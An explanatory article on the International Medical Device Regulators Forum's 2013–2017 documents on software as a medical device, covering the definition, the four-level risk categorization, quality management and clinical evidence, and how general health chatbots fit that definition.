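# The IMDRF documents on software as a medical device, 2013–2017

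## The four documents and the definition of software as a medical device

Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a medical machine. A program that examines images of a skin lesion to tell whether it is malignant is SaMD, but the code that runs the motor of an infusion pump is not. The term comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose working group wrote four documents on such software between 2013 and 2017. The documents have no legal force, but regulators have drawn on them for conventional software and later for products that use artificial intelligence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the last of the four as guidance, then withdrew that guidance in January 2026.

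### The forum and its working group

IMDRF is a voluntary group of medical device regulators. According to IMDRF, officials from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United States met the World Health Organization in Ottawa in October 2011 to set it up. It took over the mission of the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a body of regulators and industry representatives that disbanded in 2012. Industry has a different role in IMDRF, because the founding statement, IMDRF (2011), reserves the management committee for regulatory officials, though working groups may call on outside experts.

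Bakul Patel of the FDA chaired the SaMD group. The membership list on the group's web page, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, includes regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan, Singapore, Sweden and the European Commission. The group also included an employee of Fujifilm, delegates of two trade associations, and researchers from Duke, Toronto and Southern California. People outside the group could comment on drafts. Patel (2014), in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, a set of slides for the forum, counted more than 700 comments on the second document. Patel (2015), in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, reported about 500 comments from 34 organizations on the third.

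The four documents go by their IMDRF codes:

- N10, *Key Definitions*, 9 December 2013. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) gives regulators and manufacturers a common definition of SaMD.
- N12, *Possible Framework for Risk Categorization and Corresponding Considerations*, 18 September 2014. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts SaMD into four categories by its impact on patients and public health.
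- N23, *Application of Quality Management System*, 2 October 2015. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2015) explains to software firms how the quality rules for medical devices apply to their ordinary engineering work.
- N41, *Clinical Evaluation*, 21 September 2017. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) describes the evidence a manufacturer needs to show that the software's output is clinically meaningful.

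The group closed after N41. IMDRF formed a new one in 2022, and according to IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026), Health Canada and the FDA now co-chair it. The new group's first publication, N81 of January 2025, builds on N10 and N12 and covers the risks of medical device software more broadly.

### Why rules for hardware fitted badly

N12 describes existing device rules as focused mainly on physical harm. They consider whether a device sends energy or substances into the body, how invasive it is, how close it comes to sensitive organs and how long it stays in use. A program that reads brain scans to tell a stroke caused by a blocked vessel from one caused by bleeding would look harmless on most of those measures, because it doesn't touch the patient or emit anything. But the two kinds of stroke need different treatment, and a wrong answer could be fatal. N41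 traces the risks of SaMD largely to inaccurate or incorrect output that affects how clinicians manage a patient.

The group also had practical worries. Software makers work in short cycles and change their products often. Copies spread beyond the maker's control, users may not install updates, and the same program can behave differently on different hardware. The makers were also, in Patel's words, "often new to medical device regulations".

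These practical worries are a weaker reason for treating SaMD separately, because the software inside a pump also needs updates, and N12 lists most of these worries as problems of medical device software in general. The mismatch over harm is a stronger reason, because rules that grade devices by what they do to the body give little basis for grading a device that only produces an answer.

### Voluntary principles, and categories that are not classes

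N41 states the legal status of the whole IMDRF series: "They are not regulations." Each jurisdiction may choose whether to adopt the principles within its own framework. N12 is more cautious, stating that its approach needs further work before regulators can use it for regulatory purposes. Consultation may have contributed to that caution. Patel's slides show that the public draft of N12 contained a section on "Recommended Controls & Oversight". The final text replaced that section with "considerations" for manufacturers and added an appendix on how the document's categories relate to legal classification.

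A SaMD category only ranks the impact of the software's information on patients and public health, and no certificate, inspection or filing follows from it. A risk class, by contrast, is a grade that the law of a particular place gives to a device, and duties follow from it. In Great Britain, for example, a device in class IIa or above needs certification from an outside body, according to *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

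One product can therefore have a single SaMD category and several legal classes, one for each market where its maker sells it. The numerals add to the confusion because category III does not mean class III, even though the categories now rise in the same direction as the classes in British and American law. The draft of N12 numbered the categories from I for very high impact to IV for low, before the group reversed the order. The categories and classes are related, however, because IMDRF based the categories substantially on the reasoning behind the GHTF's classification rules, including risk to individuals, risk to public health and the skill of the user.

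### The definition, part by part

In N10, IMDRF defined SaMD as software "intended to be used for one or more medical purposes" that serves those purposes "without being part of a hardware medical device". The term replaced "standalone software". Nearly every phrase in the definition has a technical meaning.

The group took its list of medical purposes from the GHTF. The list includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, and much the same for injuries. It also includes investigating or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process, supporting life, controlling conception, disinfecting devices, and providing information from tests on specimens taken from the body. For SaMD, the group added suggestions for mitigating a disease and aids to diagnosis, screening, prognosis and prediction, so the definition covers software that only helps a doctor reach a diagnosis.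 It does not cover programs for patient registration, appointment scheduling or video calls, even if a clinic relies on them, or a program that predicts when an X-ray tube will need replacing.

The phrase "without being part of" is the most likely to mislead. Under N10's notes, software is part of a hardware medical device when the hardware needs it to achieve its intended medical purpose. This is true wherever the software is located and even if it is sold separately. A program that is useless without a scanner's images can still be SaMD, provided the scanner can achieve its own intended purpose without the program.

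A further note excludes software whose purpose is to drive a hardware medical device. Such software is still regulated. N10 divides medical-purpose software into SaMD and software *in* a medical device, and regulators already had rules for the latter.

The computing platform makes no difference either. SaMD can run on a phone, on a hospital server or in the cloud. N12 gives the example of a program that diagnoses a condition using the motion sensor in a consumer digital camera. The program runs on the camera's embedded processor but is still SaMD, because the camera has no medical purpose and the program is therefore not part of a medical hardware device.

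Whether software is a medical device then depends on its intended use. N10 repeats the GHTF definition of intended use as the "objective intent of the manufacturer", as reflected in the specifications, instructions and other information the manufacturer provides. "Objective" points to evidence that an outsider can read, rather than the company's private intentions. The group added that sales and marketing materials may count as information from the manufacturer, so software with a modest instruction leaflet could still be a medical device if the company makes medical claims in an advertisement.

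The manufacturer here is whoever takes responsibility for designing or making the device and offers it under their own name, even if another firm did the work. Anyone who changes the intended use of someone else's device and offers it under their own name becomes the manufacturer of the modified device.

### The definition applied

Makers and their lawyers often could not tell whether a program stood alone or was part of a piece of hardware, as the National Law Review (2014) noted when N12 came out. The group addressed this problem with an appendix of examples, five of which show how the parts of the definition work together.

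| Software | Medical purpose? | Does medical hardware need it to function, or does it drive that hardware? | SaMD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the motor and pumping in an infusion pump | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone viewer for diagnostic images from an MRI scanner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breast-cancer detection running inside the imaging machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planning software for radiotherapy | Yes | No | Yes |
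| Encryption of data sent from a medical device | No | Irrelevant | No |

Where software runs does not determine whether it is SaMD, as the breast-cancer program shows most clearly. It runs on a general-purpose computer inside the imaging machine, but it is SaMD because the machine can take images without it. The MRI viewer, which runs on a phone that may be miles from the scanner, is SaMD for the same reason. By this logic, the pump's control software would remain part of the pump even if it ran on a server in another building, because the pump cannot deliver medication without it. Encryption software is not SaMD because it has no medical purpose.

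Radiotherapy planning software is harder to classify. It calculates treatment parameters for a particular tumor, which are then used by a linear accelerator, the machine that delivers the radiation. IMDRF counted the software as SaMD because it treated supplying parameters to a machine as different from driving it. That distinction is thin. N12 also counts as SaMD a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. If the program directly commanded an insulin pump, the exclusion for software that drives hardware would seem to apply, even though the calculation would be the same and a wrong dose no less dangerous. N12's description of software that "treats" blurs the distinction further, since it includes providing therapy by connecting to other medical devices.

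Another weakness is that both halves of the definition depend on how the manufacturer describes its own product. Whether hardware "needs" a program depends on what the manufacturer says the hardware is for. If a company sold its imaging machine as one that finds tumors, and not just as one that takes pictures, the detection program would be necessary to the machine's purpose and arguably part of the machine.

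### A chatbot with no stated medical purpose

That reliance causes the most difficulty with general-purpose chatbots. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Some of the answers may closely resemble those of a regulated diagnostic app. But if the maker claims no medical purpose in its specifications, instructions or marketing, the chatbot is not SaMD under N10, and the other three documents do not apply. The British regulator, the MHRA, took much the same view in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It considered purely general-purpose models with no medical claims unlikely to qualify as devices, but said that models a developer adapts or directs toward medical purposes probably would.

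Critics think N10 relies too heavily on intended use. It assumes that a product does roughly what its maker designed it to do. That is true of a program that stores blood pressure readings, but much less so of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, which will answer questions that nobody planned for. In February 2026 the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, companies and academics to discuss the problem. The resulting report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, is not agency policy, but it concedes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what the model produces. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* adds that a product's behavior can shift significantly because of the model alone.

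The workshop's delegates thought that a model that outputs "You have this disease" should be judged by its actual function and risk, and that neither stated intent nor a disclaimer was enough to keep it outside the device rules. They were less concerned about "You may have this disease", which leaves the decision to the user. I would not want to base a regulation on that difference in wording, since a worried patient may act on either sentence. Their stronger point is that a regulated product with strict guardrails may lose its users to a general chatbot that has none, so the current regulatory boundary could push people toward the tools with the least oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

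Defenders of intended use reply that it was never the same thing as the manufacturer's disclaimer. The MHRA's guidance of July 2026 covers ambient voice products, which listen to a consultation and write it up. Under the guidance, a product that summarizes the conversation for the doctor to check is not a medical device, but a product with the same function becomes one if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA also warns that a "not for diagnosis" notice does not help if the maker states or implies medical claims elsewhere.

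ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, is harder to classify. In the announcement, OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also invites users to connect their medical records and get help understanding recent test results. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* described marketing material in which users ask for ways to relieve symptoms. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the product already meets the US definition of a medical device. In their reading of US law, the FDA may infer intent from a product's design, how it is distributed and what its maker knows about how customers use it. They treat a lack of guardrails against self-diagnosis as a design choice, and therefore as evidence of intent.

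The marketing part of this argument is persuasive, and N10 supports it. Explaining a person's own blood test to them is close to several purposes on the GHTF list. The rest of the argument goes beyond N10, which relies on information that the manufacturer provides and does not mention what customers do. MHRA also takes the narrower view that misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently create a new intended purpose, though manufacturers must design their products to behave consistently with the stated one. If missing guardrails were enough to prove medical intent, many general chatbots would be medical devices.

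So the reply works quite well for a product with "Health" in its name and much less well for a plain chatbot whose maker says nothing about medicine. It also gives makers a reason to say nothing. The maker of the second voice product in the MHRA's example could take it outside the device rules by deleting its medical claims, without changing the code.

Reason (2025), writing about mental health chatbots, opposed closing the gap, arguing that device status would impose costly regulation on simple tools that benefit people in need. This objection is to the burden of regulation and does not address whether intended use is a good way to decide who bears it.

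The definition is easier to apply when a company declares a medical purpose. McGuireWoods reported that UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first SaMD to use patient-facing large language models. In September, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement. The position is clearer for commercial chatbots, which currently fall outside the FDA's purview. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on the subject as a request for views, with no change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper offers a way to assess the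 risk of such software but does not explain which functions are medical devices.

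## How the 2014 framework sorts software into four risk categories

Under N12, the manufacturer categorizes a SaMD program by what role its output plays in a decision about care and how serious the patient's situation is. Together, these two factors determine the program's category, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact).

### The two factors

IMDRF calls the role of the output its "significance". Significance has three levels, which differ mainly in how soon someone will act on the output.

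- *Treat or diagnose*: someone will act immediately or in the near term. Software at this level delivers therapy, often through another device, or it diagnoses, screens for or detects a disease.
- *Drive clinical management*: the output guides the next test or the next treatment. Such software helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or use a drug safely, predicts the risk of a disease, sorts patients by urgency, or picks out early signs of illness.
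- *Inform clinical management*: the output triggers no immediate or near-term action. It sets out options or gathers relevant information in one place.

The healthcare situation also has three levels.

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why accuracy matters | To avoid death, long-term disability or other serious decline | To avoid needless procedures such as biopsies, or irreversible long-term harm | Important, but not critical to avoiding irreversible harm |
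| Disease | Life-threatening, including incurable states | Moderate in progression, often curable | Slow and predictable, manageable even if incurable |
| Treatment | Major, sometimes urgent | Not major, not normally urgent | Minor, usually noninvasive |
| Patients | Fragile, such as children or high-risk groups | Not fragile | People who may not be patients at all |
| Users | Specially trained | Trained or lay | Trained or lay |

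IMDRF does not specify how many of these criteria a product must meet. Its examples suggest that a few are enough, since it treats a suspicious skin lesion as critical without mentioning fragile patients. Trained users ought to make software safer, so the row on users is probably a clue to the kind of disease involved. Software for specialists often deals with grave conditions. Under a separate rule, a serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialists.

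### The definition statement and the table

The manufacturer describes the product's intended use in a structured definition statement. Part A gives the significance of the output and the medical purpose it serves, and Part B gives the healthcare situation. Part C describes the core functionality, which includes only the features essential to the role and situation in A and B.

Parts A and B determine the category. Part C helps the manufacturer manage later changes, because it identifies the features whose alteration could move the product to another category. The table itself has nine cells:

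| Role of the output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives care | III | II | I |
| Informs care | II | I | I |

Software that covers several situations belongs in the highest category that applies. One of IMDRF's examples is a program that combines laboratory test results to recommend diagnoses relating to kidney function, cardiac risk and anemia. Some of those conditions may be non-serious, but others are serious, so the program belongs in category II.

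A module keeps its own category when it is part of a larger system. A program that stores blood pressure readings would therefore stay in category I even if a hospital connected it to a stroke detector. If a change to the software alters the definition statement, the manufacturer has to recategorize the software using the new statement.

### The table as a sum

IMDRF does not present the table as arithmetic, but a simple sum reproduces it. Score significance 0 for inform, 1 for drive and 2 for treat or diagnose. Score the situation 0 for non-serious, 1 for serious and 2 for critical. Then:

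category = significance + situation, with a minimum of I

Software that distinguishes between types of acute stroke scores 2 + 2 = 4, which puts it in category IV. Software that informs care in a non-serious situation scores 0 but goes in category I, because that is the lowest category. The rule gives the correct category for all nine cells of the framework's table.

Read this way, the table lets a step down in significance cancel a step up in seriousness. Software that only supplies background information about a life-threatening disease therefore falls in the same category, II, as software that diagnoses a minor one. Neither factor can take a product above II by itself, so software that only informs cannot reach III, however serious the disease.

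Other formulas would rank some products differently. If IMDRF had scored each factor from 1 to 3 and multiplied the scores, software that drives care in a serious situation would score 4, while the other two combinations in category II would score 3.

N12's categories rank software only by how much depends on its output being accurate. Neither factor measures how likely the software is to be wrong, whereas conventional risk management combines the severity of a harm with its probability.

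### Two programs for skin lesions

Each step up in significance raises the category by one, except where both levels fall in category I, so the wording of Part A can change a program's category. Two of IMDRF's examples concern skin lesions. One program calculates the fractal dimension of a lesion and the surrounding skin, a measure of how irregular their patterns are, then maps the growth and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign. It belongs in category IV because it diagnoses a condition that may be life-threatening. The other program only aids the diagnosis, by taking pictures or monitoring growth to supplement the information a clinician uses to decide whether a lesion is malignant, and so falls in category III.

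Changing how a program is described can change its category, even if the code stays the same. If the maker of the first program described its output as a supplement to a dermatologist's own examination, the category would fall from IV to III, even if busy dermatologists kept accepting the answer as before. Comparing the two programs does not prove this, because they also do different things.

The manufacturer might even argue for category II, because IMDRF's explanation describes the second program as "aggregating relevant information", a phrase that also appears in the definition of informing care. But marketing material may count as evidence of intended use, so a company would struggle to advertise a program as a diagnostic tool and categorize it as an aid. Still, careful and consistent wording could lower the category without making the product any safer.

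### Examples that do not fit the criteria

Some of N12's examples seem to conflict with its own definitions. For example, IMDRF puts a program that predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease in category II, citing the criterion for informing care in a critical situation. But the accompanying explanation refers to early signs of disease and a condition that is not normally time-critical, which fits the criterion for driving care in a serious situation.

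The citation is probably a mistake. N12 contains two similar risk scores, one for colorectal cancer in high-risk people (category III) and one for migraine in healthy people (category I), and IMDRF cites a "drive" criterion for both. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because both cells are in category II. Two people can disagree about both factors and still arrive at the same category.

A second example is more troubling. The software takes data from sensors worn by elderly patients with several chronic conditions, identifies a fast heart rate or signs of respiratory infection, and alerts caregivers. IMDRF places it in category I, as informing care in a serious situation. But the framework lists identifying early signs of disease under driving care, which would put the software in category II. The patients might also count as fragile, which would point toward a critical situation and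 category III. IMDRF says the information will not trigger immediate or near-term action. That is hard to believe when the alert tells a caregiver that an elderly patient may have a chest infection.

Some examples also seem to conflict with the rule on lay users. An app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper is in category III because it provides treatment in a serious situation. If the sleeper uses it without specialist support, the rule makes the situation critical and moves the app to category IV. A program for self-assessing hearing loss would move from category I to II for the same reason. IMDRF does not mention whether specialists support these users, so the categories may be defensible, but the examples give manufacturers little help in applying the rule.

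### What the categories leave out

The main objection to the table is that IMDRF lists 16 aspects that can raise or lower the danger to patients, but builds the categories from two broad factors that capture only some of them. The transparency of the software, the quality of the clinical evidence and the complexity of the underlying model do not set the category. Two stroke programs with the same definition statement would both be in category IV, even if one had strong evidence and an explanation of how it reached its answers and the other had neither.

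This matters particularly for AI. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025) warn in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* that human oversight can become difficult or impossible when a system's logic is obscure, and that it may be less effective among inexperienced users, who might benefit most from the tools. Automation is another gap. An interviewee in *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024), speaking of device classification rules generally, said they capture automation only through broad concepts such as "informing or driving treatment".

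IMDRF replies that the category comes from the intended use, and that a statement of intended use reveals only some of the 16 aspects. The rest depend on how each manufacturer builds its product, and N12 covers them separately as "considerations". For example, it advises manufacturers to be open about the limitations of their algorithms and the quality of their data, so that users can question the output. It also warns that users may come to rely too heavily on software.

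The reply works well for clinical evidence. A category can help decide how closely to check a product, as N41 later proposed for independent review. If good evidence lowered the category, manufacturers could use the evidence that needs checking to reduce how closely it is checked.

The 2014 framework's table accounts less well for the user's ability to spot errors. IMDRF includes this factor indirectly, by assuming that users are more likely to notice a mistake when treatment is not urgent or invasive. But extra time helps only if they have something to examine. A doctor with a week to consider an unexplained risk score may be no more able to find an error than one with five minutes.

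Rademakers and colleagues instead propose a score for AI devices, excluding large language models, that covers technical and clinical performance and the clinical basis for the output. A device with a high score would need extensive clinical studies before approval, while the manufacturer of a device with a low score could gather more of the evidence afterward. The team consulted 33 clinical experts in one round of voting and 26 in the next, and 80% supported using a scoring system to guide evidence requirements. This support does not show that the score predicts harm better than N12's table.

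### Trying the table on real products

The most detailed trial of the table, *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification* (Alon, Stern and Torous, 2020), covered the top ten apps in each of the Apple and Google stores for six conditions: addiction, anxiety, depression, diabetes, high blood pressure and schizophrenia. Two coders downloaded and used all 120 apps. They applied the FDA's version of the table, which the agency had adapted for a pilot program that would have exempted category I from review.

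The coders judged that 95 apps targeted a non-serious condition, 7 a serious one and 18 a critical one, which was schizophrenia in every case. They classed 30 apps as informing care, 42 as driving care and 42 as treating or diagnosing. The other 6 offered no health advice and did not fit any level of significance. In total, 58 apps would have been exempt and 62 would have fallen into categories II to IV.

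Because so many apps were in the non-serious column, whether an app was exempt usually depended on whether it drove care or provided treatment. All 20 diabetes apps were exempt, but 17 of the 20 anxiety apps were not, largely because they offered treatment. Under this coding, a meditation app that claims to relieve anxiety ranks above an app that helps someone track their diabetes. The result for diabetes depends partly on how the coders judged the condition, since IMDRF's own example of an insulin calculator is in category II because IMDRF regards that use as serious.

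Alon and colleagues found it hard to separate monitoring from treatment, especially in mental health, where recording symptoms can itself make people feel better. They also interpreted the categories differently from IMDRF, counting any entry of personal data to monitor symptoms as driving care, whereas IMDRF gives an asthma symptom diary as an example of software that only informs it. They concluded that coders would probably need clearer guidance and extensive training to agree reliably.

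They did not measure that agreement, because the coders settled their differences by discussion. Two studies of other classification schemes give some idea of how much agreement to expect. Both report kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Study | Scheme | Products | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freyer, Wrona and colleagues (2024), in *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification* | EU legal risk classes | 69 apps with game-like features | Kappa 0.33 |
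| *Medical Mobile App Classification Using the National Institute for Health and Care* | Evidence tiers from a British health body | 76 apps from a National Health Service library | Kappa 0.32, with disagreement on 34 apps |

These figures don't apply directly to N12, whose table has fewer inputs than EU law. But the raters had a similar task. They judged from a product's description what it was for and how much depended on it, and their agreement was poor to fair. Untrained raters using N12 would probably not agree much more.

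Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022) reports risk levels from 1 to 4 for 130 AI devices, assigned "according to an FDA proposal". None of the 54 devices rated high-risk had undergone a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start of the research. The risk levels may not correspond to N12's categories, but if they do, a high category had not led to stronger clinical studies.

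*Revolutionizing Healthcare* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Quesada-Villaseñor and colleagues, 2024), a review of one company's X-ray software, sorts 141 algorithms by risk level: 11 at level I, 71 at II, 50 at III and 9 at IV. The review explains the levels using N12's criteria but credits the FDA with assigning them, whereas the Stanford researchers assigned levels themselves. The figures, which place 121 of the 141 algorithms in levels II and III, are therefore best treated as approximate.

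In N12's table, a smaller role in care can offset a more serious condition, so some ratings look strange at first. For example, a program that assesses blood flow in the brain is at level II, below one that detects bone fractures, at level III. This order could follow from N12 if the first program only informed care in a critical situation and the second diagnosed a serious condition.

### What N81 adds

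IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, covers many of the aspects that N12 left out of its table. It applies to all medical device software, including software inside hardware, which N12 excluded. N81 keeps the critical, serious and non-serious levels as one of 15 features that a manufacturer might describe. The features fall into four groups: the medical problem, the context of use, the function of the software, and how it changes.

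The features now include autonomy, which ranges from software that acts without any user intervention to software whose output a person weighs before deciding. They also include explainability, which ranges from logic that a user can evaluate to a black box. Another feature covers who controls updates and whether the software retrains itself.

For each relevant feature, the manufacturer asks why it matters to the intended use and what hazardous situations could follow. IMDRF also suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1 when estimating risk, because experts have no agreed way to calculate it. The manufacturer then asks how likely a failure is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

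In one worked example, a program searches health records for people with prediabetes and sends a doctor only the cases above a certain threshold. The doctor can catch false positives by checking those cases but never sees the ones the program passed over, so a missed patient may remain undetected. The longer list can reveal this difference between the two kinds of error, but N12's table does not include it. IMDRF still considers the overall risk fairly low because the condition is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it.

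In another example, a pain-relief program has two versions. One supplements medication for cancer patients having chemotherapy, and the other treats people with osteoarthritis who cannot take other pain medication. N12 would tend to rank the cancer version higher because the patients are more fragile and their disease is more dangerous. But IMDRF reasons in N81 that the osteoarthritis version could carry more risk, because those patients have no other pain relief if the software fails.

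N81 describes the features in detail but gives no formula for turning them into a category. IMDRF explicitly declines to prescribe a single "correct" category for any device and leaves each jurisdiction to weigh the features under its own rules. Two manufacturers could describe the same product fully and still put it in different categories.

N81 supplements N12 and does not replace it. During the consultation, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) reported "widespread confusion" on this point in its *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024) and proposed a clarifying sentence. The final text contains nearly the same sentence. EFPIA also asked how a product's ability to learn should affect its place in N12's four categories, but the final text does not explain this. A manufacturer can now use IMDRF's vocabulary to describe software that retrains itself, but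 N12's table will still place that software in the same category as before.

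## Quality management and clinical evidence

The last two IMDRF documents, N23 on quality management and N41 on clinical evidence, deal with the accuracy of the software's output, which categorization does not improve.

### Device rules for software firms

IMDRF wrote N23 mainly for software firms that follow good engineering practice but don't know the quality rules for medical devices. It also had in mind people inside established device companies who need to explain those rules to programmers. N23 adds no new standard and doesn't teach software engineering. It describes a quality management system (QMS), meaning the organization, processes and records by which a manufacturer controls quality, in three layers:

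- *Leadership and organizational support*: managers assign responsibility, provide staff and equipment, and audit the system.
- *Lifecycle support processes*: these run throughout the product's life and include planning, risk management, version control, the handling of complaints and the supervision of suppliers.
- *Realization and use processes*: these take the software from requirements through design, coding and testing to installation, maintenance and retirement.

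Much of N23 translates between the terms used by programmers and device regulators. Regulators call software requirements "design inputs" and call a release that fails to meet them a "nonconforming" product. The main addition is patient safety. IMDRF asks software teams to track risks to patients in the same way that they already track risks to their schedule and budget.

N23 uses two fictitious companies to show how a firm can fit these processes to its size. Magna, a large company, has its code reviewed by several coders who did not work on it. Parva, a start-up, has only one expert in its chosen operating system, so the expert writes code that is easy to read, and a colleague without that expertise reviews it. IMDRF accepts both reviews as independent. But Parva's reviewer may miss errors that only an expert would recognize, and N23 warns that a simple data overwrite could harm a patient.

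The cross-references in N23 are out of date. IMDRF linked each part of N23 to the rules of several countries and to the 2003 edition of ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices. *New ISO 13485* (Mezher, 2016) reported that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) released a new edition in late February 2016, less than five months after N23, with a three-year transition. The ISO catalog now lists the 2003 edition as withdrawn (ISO, 2003) and the 2016 edition as current after a review in 2025 (ISO, 2016).

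The US rules have changed too. Since 2 February 2026 they have incorporated the 2016 edition by reference, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), and they now specifically require risk management. ANSI's *Outline of Changes to ISO 13485:2016 Compared with the Previous Edition* lists a risk-based approach among the additions to the standard. N23 already recommended managing risk throughout the software's life, so its advice is less dated than its clause numbers.

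FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of questions and answers, describes the old and new US requirements as substantially similar overall. One difference, which affects the leadership layer, is that FDA inspectors may now read a firm's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rules shielded. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a firm from inspection.

### Three kinds of evidence

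A well-run QMS can still produce software that is medically useless. In N41, IMDRF therefore asks three questions about every SaMD product.

| Kind of evidence | Question | What the manufacturer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Is the output linked to the condition it targets? | Published studies, original clinical research, guidelines from professional societies, new analysis of data collected for another purpose, or clinical trials |
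| Analytical validation | Does the software turn its inputs into accurate, reliable and precise outputs? | Tests done under the QMS or as part of good engineering practice, including tests on curated databases or existing patient data |
| Clinical validation | Does using the output achieve the intended purpose in the target population and in the context of care? | Existing studies of the same use, existing studies of another use if the manufacturer can justify extrapolating from them, or new clinical data |

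The structure closely follows the GHTF's process for laboratory tests, which N41 reproduces in an appendix for comparison. The parallel makes sense because a blood test, like SaMD, affects patients mostly through the information it gives.

The three kinds of evidence are not interchangeable. A program could correctly calculate a number that has nothing to do with the disease, or measure the right thing too erratically for the result to be usable.

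### A skin-lesion program as an example

The public draft of August 2016 includes worked examples, which the final text omits. One is a program that compares color-calibrated photos of a person's skin over time. It flags lesions that are clearly abnormal or more likely to become so, and sends the photos to a dermatologist, who decides which lesions to remove and test. IMDRF treated it as diagnostic software that drives care in a critical situation, which puts it in category III.

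The manufacturer first needs evidence that the features the program measures are linked to skin cancer. Literature searches and clinical research could supply this evidence. IMDRF suggested well-known rules such as ABCD, a checklist of a mole's asymmetry, border, color and diameter. But the program also tracks texture and reflectivity, and if its output relied heavily on those, the manufacturer might need to establish a new association. N41 calls such associations "novel" and gives the example of combining mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to detect declining health.

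Analytical validation comes next. The program should give the same result each time it runs on the same photo. The draft also called for checking how much the output changes with the input, such as an image's resolution or lighting. It included an instruction for manufacturers to keep training data separate from test data. The final text omits that instruction, which matters for AI because a program can do well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones.

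For clinical validation, IMDRF wanted evidence that the program could sort lesions into high and low risk as efficiently as a dermatologist. The manufacturer could run a prospective trial, or test the program on a validated database of past lesions, provided users' photos would be as good as those in the database. That condition may be hard to meet if people take the photos at home.

Either study also needs a correct answer to compare with the program's output. This is usually a specialist's reading of tissue under a microscope, but the draft cites research in which specialists agreed only 35–58% of the time when grading abnormal moles. They also often disagreed with their own reading of the same slide six months later. The program's measured accuracy would therefore depend partly on whose reading the manufacturer used.

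The standard for clinical validation is also unclear. In the final text, IMDRF defines "clinically meaningful" as a positive impact on health, which suggests that patients should end up better off. But the definition also covers outcomes related to the software's function, such as diagnosis, and the suggested measures include sensitivity and specificity, which only describe how often the program is right. A manufacturer could argue that an accurate skin-lesion program had passed without showing that fewer people die of skin cancer. The looser reading is more practical for software that changes every few months, since a trial of patient outcomes could take years. But accuracy alone does not show whether dermatologists make better decisions with the program than without it.

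### Why the target population matters

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Neither tells a user how likely a flagged result is to be correct. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the condition:

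PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the skin-lesion program has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its maker tests it on two groups of 1,000 lesions. One group comes from people checking their moles at home, and 1% of the lesions are malignant. The other comes from patients whose doctors have referred them to a specialist, and 20% are malignant.

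| | Home users (1%) | Referred patients (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 10 | 200 |
| Malignant lesions flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Benign lesions | 990 | 800 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 ÷ 108 = 8% | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% |
| Malignant lesions missed | 1 | 20 |

Among home users, 11 of every 12 alarms are false, and each could lead to worry or an unnecessary biopsy. Among referred patients, most alarms are correct, but about 1 in 37 of the lesions the program clears is malignant, compared with 1 in 892 among home users. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because sensitivity and specificity may differ between the groups.

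The 2016 draft noted that predictive value depends on prevalence. The final text dropped that note, but the question that clinical validation has to answer still includes the target population. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a study of software in referred patients supports a version for the general public, even if the code is identical.

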